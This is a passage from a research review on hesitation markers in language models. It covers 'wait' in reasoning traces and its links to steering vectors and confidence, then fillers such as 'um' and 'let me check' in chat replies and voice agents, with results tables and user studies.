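| Model | Vector | Hesitation: subtracted / added | Confidence rating: subtracted / added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | +36.1 / −22.4 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | +25.8 / −29.8 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
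| Qwen3-32B | Confidence | +42.3 / −22.2 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Commitment | +39.9 / −24.2 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | +40.3 / −34.1 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Commitment | +43.2 / −38.2 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

The confidence vector changed both hesitation and the ratings, while the commitment vector mostly changed only hesitation. Many ratings were already near 9, so they had little room to rise. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. The logit lens linked Olmo's confidence vector to words such as "questionable" and "flawless", and the commitment vectors largely to words such as "However" and "But". So there seem to be at least two ways to change the probability of "wait", one through something like confidence and one that acts more directly on the word itself.

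Confident wording had less effect on the next word than steering with the confidence vector. Replacing a proposal with a confident sentence changed the probability of hesitation by at most about 6% of its original value, whereas adding the vector at the proposal's last token lowered it by 48–71%. However, *appending* a confident sentence was better than steering at getting the models to finish soon afterwards.

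Without any steering, hesitation was also less likely when the activations matched the confidence vector more closely, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.68. In Olmo and Qwen3, a closer match also correlated with stopping (0.49 and 0.64), but in the distilled model it did not (0.00). The distilled model may have learned to link low confidence with writing "wait" without learning to use confidence when deciding to stop. Even in the other models, confidence doesn't end every trace, and some stop with a remark that the model has already spent a lot of time on the problem.

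*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tracked individual features through 146 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B went off topic and then corrected itself with phrases such as "Wait, that's not right". Features associated with self-correction were active throughout the off-topic text. Features associated with backtracking rose as the correction approached and peaked just after it began. This order is consistent with the model detecting a problem before putting it into words. But the model successfully corrected itself in all 146 episodes, so the data can't show whether the early features are less active when no correction follows.

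Other studies suggest that many parts of a model carry related information. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) found attention heads whose activations distinguish straightforward reasoning from behaviours such as verification. *U-Space* (2026) introduces a method for measuring several kinds of uncertainty at each token and inducing uncertainty by steering.

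### What the base model can already do

Ward and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning teaches a model to use signals it already has. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested a broader version of this idea by building hybrids of base and reasoning models. The base model wrote the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have produced a different token, a classifier used the reasoning model's activations to select a steering vector and applied it to the base model. The classifier chose from 5 to 15 vectors, each for one type of reasoning step.

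The results depended on the reasoning model's training. When it was trained with reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model. For Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. With distilled reasoning models, the hybrids closed only 11% of the gap on average.

In tests on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, random vectors made the hybrids worse than the base model, and choosing a type of step at random closed only 20–28% of the gap. So both the content of the vectors and the choice of which one to use mattered. But the reasoning model also determined where to steer and helped set the strength, so some of the improvement may come from its guidance rather than from abilities the base model already had.

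The paper's title therefore applies mainly to the models trained by reinforcement learning alone. These belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, and Kou and colleagues report that the 32B version hardly ever writes "wait". In this study, the base models "know" how to carry out useful steps, not when to write a particular word.

Steering the base model of distilled Llama-8B closed essentially none of the gap. Ward and colleagues studied the same pair of models and also found that the base model didn't backtrack when steered. The base model has a relevant signal, and fine-tuning seems to have connected it to backtracking.

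### A possible cause and the usual one

If adding a vector to a model's activations makes it produce "wait", then activity in that direction can cause the word. It may rarely do so when nothing is added, just as pressing the test button sets off a smoke alarm but is not why the alarm usually sounds.

Suppose a model's activations along some direction normally vary between −1 and 1, and adding 8 makes "wait" common. This doesn't show that the normal variation affects how often the word appears. Ward and colleagues' vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, which is one reason they think the model normally combines several signals. Cheng and colleagues also warn that models may naturally use the confidence direction less than steering does.

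*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examined this problem with vectors for particular tasks, which were much larger than the models' natural changes in activation. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.82 on the study's scale, while comparison vectors of the same size had effects of at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, but three comparison vectors had larger effects, from 0.61 to 0.67, and a random direction had an effect of only 0.18. Random noise can therefore be too easy a control, so Ward and colleagues' comparison with vectors for other behaviours is more convincing.

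Removing something that is naturally present gives better evidence about what usually causes "wait". When Hu and colleagues removed features, most of the "wait"s disappeared. The scores that Troitskii and colleagues gave their features estimate the same kind of effect. These tests identify components that the word normally depends on, but not necessarily what activated those components.

An experimenter could test whether low confidence is the usual trigger by finding natural drops along the value axis just before "Wait" and restoring only the activations along that axis to their level one sentence earlier. Many of the "Wait"s should disappear if the drops cause them. Making equally small changes in other directions would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

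## Hesitation in chat replies and synthetic speech

Hesitation markers outside reasoning traces are addressed to a reader or listener. "Good question, let me think" is partly polite, and a voice assistant's "one moment" may stop a caller from hanging up. The habit hypothesis is therefore initially more plausible here, although some of the delays in speech are real.

### Stalling, hedging and correcting in chat replies

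Stalling phrases such as "Let me think" postpone the answer without changing it, while hedges such as "It's probably 13 boxes" qualify the claim. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged more often when they were wrong, so hedges in final answers are somewhat informative about whether the answer is correct. We can't extend this result to stalling, because a model can stall before a high-confidence answer or guess without stalling.

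A reasoning model has already finished its trace when it opens its reply with "let me think", so the phrase would come before new work only if the model went through the problem again in the reply. A model that writes no trace has to do its working in the reply, so the phrase may well come before a useful calculation, although "First, divide 150 by 12" would introduce the same calculation.

A correction in the middle of a reply, such as "Actually, wait, that should be 13", is more likely to have an internal cause. A model can't delete what it has written, so if a later pass detects an error, the model must either correct it in the same reply or leave it uncorrected.

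Text models seem to write very few "um"s unless asked to. In *Prompts versus Rules*, Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) had three models play customers phoning a company's voice agent. Each model wrote the customer's next turn at the same 299 points in recorded conversations. The researchers then added an instruction to include "um", "uh", repetitions and false starts at one of three frequencies. The table shows fillers per 1,000 words.

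| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Occasionally | 19.3 | 25.0 | 37.1 |
| In roughly half of sentences | 33.2 | 75.4 | 64.1 |
| In most sentences | 34.7 | 73.7 | 75.3 |

Without the instruction, all three models used hesitation markers less often than the most fluent of Clark and Fox Tree's speakers. Wang and colleagues suspect that later training, which teaches models to follow instructions and rewards the replies people prefer, discourages disfluent text. They couldn't check this because the models are closed. The models were playing callers rather than answering users, so the rates in ordinary chat could differ.

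Specific requests for hesitation seem to affect a model's output more than general style instructions do. The researchers also tested a published prompt that contains both an instruction to use "um" and "uh" and an instruction to avoid filler words. Deleting the second instruction changed the rate of fillers by no more than about a fifth.

An instruction can thus take a model from almost no "um"s to 75 per 1,000 words without making the conversation any harder. The placement of the "um"s might still depend on difficulty, in which case hard turns should contain several and easy turns none. The variance of the counts per turn divided by their mean measures this clustering. Suppose a model writes five "um"s over ten turns, a mean of 0.5. The ratio is 0.5 if five turns contain one each (variance 0.25) and 4.5 if one turn contains all five (variance 2.25). Random placement in turns of equal length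 would give about 1.

The prompted models had ratios between 0.6 and 1.0, so they spread their fillers slightly more evenly than chance. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini also put more than half of their fillers on the first word of a turn. This looks more like following an instruction than running into difficulty, though people also hesitate at the start of an utterance, when they have the most to plan.

The models wrote no extended self-corrections, even though they were prompted to include false starts. A model can insert an "um" almost anywhere, but to write a false start it has to produce text that it then abandons. A spontaneous "actually, wait" in a chat reply may therefore be harder to produce as mere decoration than an "um".

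### Hesitation added by designers

Google designed Duplex, a 2018 system that telephoned businesses to make bookings, to say "um". More recently, Wang and colleagues built a program that adds disfluencies to a model's text before a synthesizer reads it aloud.

The program draws a random number at each gap between words to decide whether to insert a disfluency. At the middle setting, the chance is 10%, and half of the disfluencies are fillers, so we would expect about 50 fillers per 1,000 words. The researchers counted 46.7. The program adds these "um"s after the model has finished the text, so they can't reflect anything in the model or help it compute. The program is meant to test voice agents on more realistic callers, so it could mislead only those agents.

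The random program's bunching ratios were 1.15 to 1.29, higher than those of the prompted models, presumably because longer turns have more places for a filler. A high ratio alone would therefore not have shown that fillers track difficulty.

### Fillers that cover a real delay

Voice agents often have to wait for a slower model or for a tool, such as a search or a database. When OpenAI's GPT-Live launched, GPT-5.5 handled hard questions in the background while the voice model kept talking. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which the developer writes a fixed message for each tool and the agent speaks it as soon as the model triggers that tool.

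Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking While Speaking*, divide the work between a small model, the Talker, and a large one, the Reasoner. When a user asks about an email, for example, the system goes through these steps:

1. A program transcribes the question and sends it to both models.
2. About half a second later, the Talker has a filler ready, such as "Let me take a moment to check your inbox."
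3. If the agent runs out of things to say before the Reasoner reports back, the program sends the Talker a silence token, and the Talker writes another filler.
4. After 7.2 seconds on average, the Reasoner sends its first piece of information, and the Talker puts it into conversational language.

The filler covers a real delay of nearly seven seconds, but the Talker generates it using only the conversation so far and the fact that nothing has arrived from the Reasoner. The Talker has no access to the Reasoner's activations, so its "let me check" can't reflect any uncertainty they may contain.

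The *number* of fillers does depend on the delay. The Talker produced an average of 2.35 per turn when the Reasoner had to search an inbox and 1.34 when it queried a database, which took 4.9 seconds. A user who hears a second filler can infer that the task is slow, as Smith and Clark's questioner could infer a delay from "um".

A filler chosen before the answer is known can turn out to be wrong. On a set of task-oriented dialogues, an automatic classifier labeled 14–19% of the fillers from several of the small models as contradicting information that the Reasoner later supplied. Such classifiers make mistakes, but a filler as specific as "I've found a table for you" would be risky.

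In *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the speech model itself learns when to stall. If a request needs a tool, the model generates a special token, then a short spoken phrase such as "Give me a moment", then a second token that sends the request to a text model.

In the training examples, the phrase starts about 0.64 seconds after the user stops speaking and takes about a second. The request therefore goes out at 1.64 seconds, and the result comes back at about 2.64. The phrase gives the speech recognizer time to finish the transcript, but it also postpones the tool call, so it may cause up to a second of the delay it covers.

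Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in Ultravox, an open voice model, when they played 100 recorded requests to six voice systems for *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*. Ultravox typically started speaking after 3.88 seconds, called its first tool after 6.01 and answered after 8.40. Gemini Live 3.1 called its first tool after 2.21 seconds and answered after 4.25. Lin and colleagues attribute part of Ultravox's slowness to the filler sentence it speaks first. Ultravox also started talking before the user had finished in 47.9% of cases.

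Hu and colleagues' hold phrase is a learned marker with an internal cause. The model produced the token that introduces the phrase for 92–97% of requests that needed a tool, so the phrase usually goes with a decision to delegate. That decision is about the kind of request, not how sure the model is of the answer.

Systems differ widely in how often they stall with filler sentences. On the same 100 requests, Gemini Live 2.5 used one in 8.9% of its responses, GPT-Realtime in 16.9%, Grok in 44.3% and Ultravox in 88.0%. Most of this range must come from training and design, because the requests can't have been ten times as hard for Ultravox as for Gemini.

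### Speech based on the reasoning itself

*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that comes closest to producing a spoken marker that reflects computation. It pairs a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a separate 0.5-billion-parameter module that talks while the reasoning continues. The module's first remark depends only on the user's question. For each later remark, the module also receives the reasoning model's activations up to that point.

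In one example, a puzzle about a leaking boat puts the shore 64 seconds away. The reasoning model wrote "Wait", treated "seconds" as a misprint for "feet", and continued. The module then told the user that it had realized the distance was 64 feet. The model was wrong, since the puzzle works in seconds, but the spoken remark accurately reported a change in its reasoning. A user could have caught the error early, although the published system can't yet handle interruptions.

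On spoken mathematics problems, the module cut the average silence from 12.82 seconds to 0.36. Accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 88.5% for a version that reasoned in silence. However, the module was often still talking when the answer was ready, which delayed the answer by 4.34 seconds on average. If the reasoning took equally long in both versions, users of the talking version waited about a third longer for the answer.

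Ao and colleagues designed the later remarks to depend on the reasoning but report no test of how much the remarks depend on it. An experimenter could give the module the activations from a different problem and see whether its remarks changed to match. If they didn't, its remarks would be based on the question alone.

### What users make of the fillers

Fillers make a wait seem shorter, even when they are unrelated to the system's progress. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people talked in virtual reality to nine characters that answered after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, a character did nothing, showed a loading icon with a sound, or made a thinking gesture and said a randomly chosen phrase such as "Hmm, let's see..."

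The gesture and phrase improved ratings of response time at the two longer delays, but not ratings of competence or engagement. The icon made no significant difference. For future applications, 35 participants preferred the gesture and phrase, 12 preferred the icon and 7 preferred neither. Because the study combined the "hmm" with the gesture, their effects can't be separated, and participants disagreed about which had helped more.

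Srinivas and colleagues had 18 people talk to their system, which uses fillers, and to a large model working alone. On a five-point scale, participants rated the system with fillers higher for speed (4.24 against 3.46) and lower for naturalness (3.83 against 4.41), while satisfaction was nearly the same. The table shows how many participants preferred each system. In the database task, one participant preferred a small model working alone.

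| Task | First filler ready (seconds) | First information from the Reasoner (seconds) | Preferred fillers | Preferred the large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 0.5 | 2.9 | 8 | 10 |
| Database lookup | 1.0 | 4.9 | 12 | 5 |
| Email search | 0.5 | 7.2 | 11 | 7 |

Only the preference in the database task was statistically clear. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that fillers help most during medium-length delays, and that a long series of them may be worse than silence.

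Annotators found Ao and colleagues' talking system more responsive than a silent one in 99.3% of cases and preferred it in 85.3%. The comparison didn't include a system that repeated "let me think", so the preference may have depended little on the content of the remarks.

### The objection that fillers mislead

*Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (Dinkar, Clavel and Vasilescu, 2022) reviews evidence that listeners use fillers and tone of voice to judge how certain a speaker is. A synthetic "um" may therefore lead people to hear doubt or careful thought where there is none.

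*Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that hesitations can help a speech agent's ratings. Participants took turns with the agent naming and finding pictures. It began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" for 26 participants and spoke fluently for the other 30. Ratings of the fluent agent's competence and dependability fell during the task, while those of the hesitant agent did not. The hesitant agent didn't seem any more human. All its speech was recorded, so participants rated it more highly for hesitations that accompanied no processing. Other studies found the opposite, including one cited by Maslych and colleagues in which simple fillers made a robot seem less intelligent.

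Silent delays can mislead in the same way. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes a study in which 240 people used a chatbot that answered after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. They rated the 2-second answers as less thoughtful and useful than the slower ones. Tan, one of the researchers, told Washington Square News (2026) that a designer could make a model seem more powerful than it is just by slowing it down. In Maslych and colleagues' study of spoken conversations, however, longer delays lowered ratings of competence. People may expect to wait for a typed answer but take silence in a spoken conversation as a sign that something has gone wrong.

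Designers reply that silence misleads users too. Agora's *Talking while waiting*, documentation for a commercial voice product, warns that users who hear silence may wonder whether the agent is still working, repeat the question or give up. OpenAI's developer guide recommends short spoken "preambles" to avoid awkward silence and unnecessary filler.

This defence works well for "I'm checking your inbox" when the agent is checking it, whichever component chose the words, but much less well for an "um" before an answer that is already complete, or for "let me think" from a system that is only waiting for a database.

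None of these speech studies reports whether a system's fillers become more common when the model is less certain or more likely to be wrong. Lin and colleagues' recordings come in three grades of difficulty, so they would allow a simple first test. If a system used fillers more often on hard requests than on easier ones that needed the same number of tool calls, its fillers might reflect more than the expected wait.
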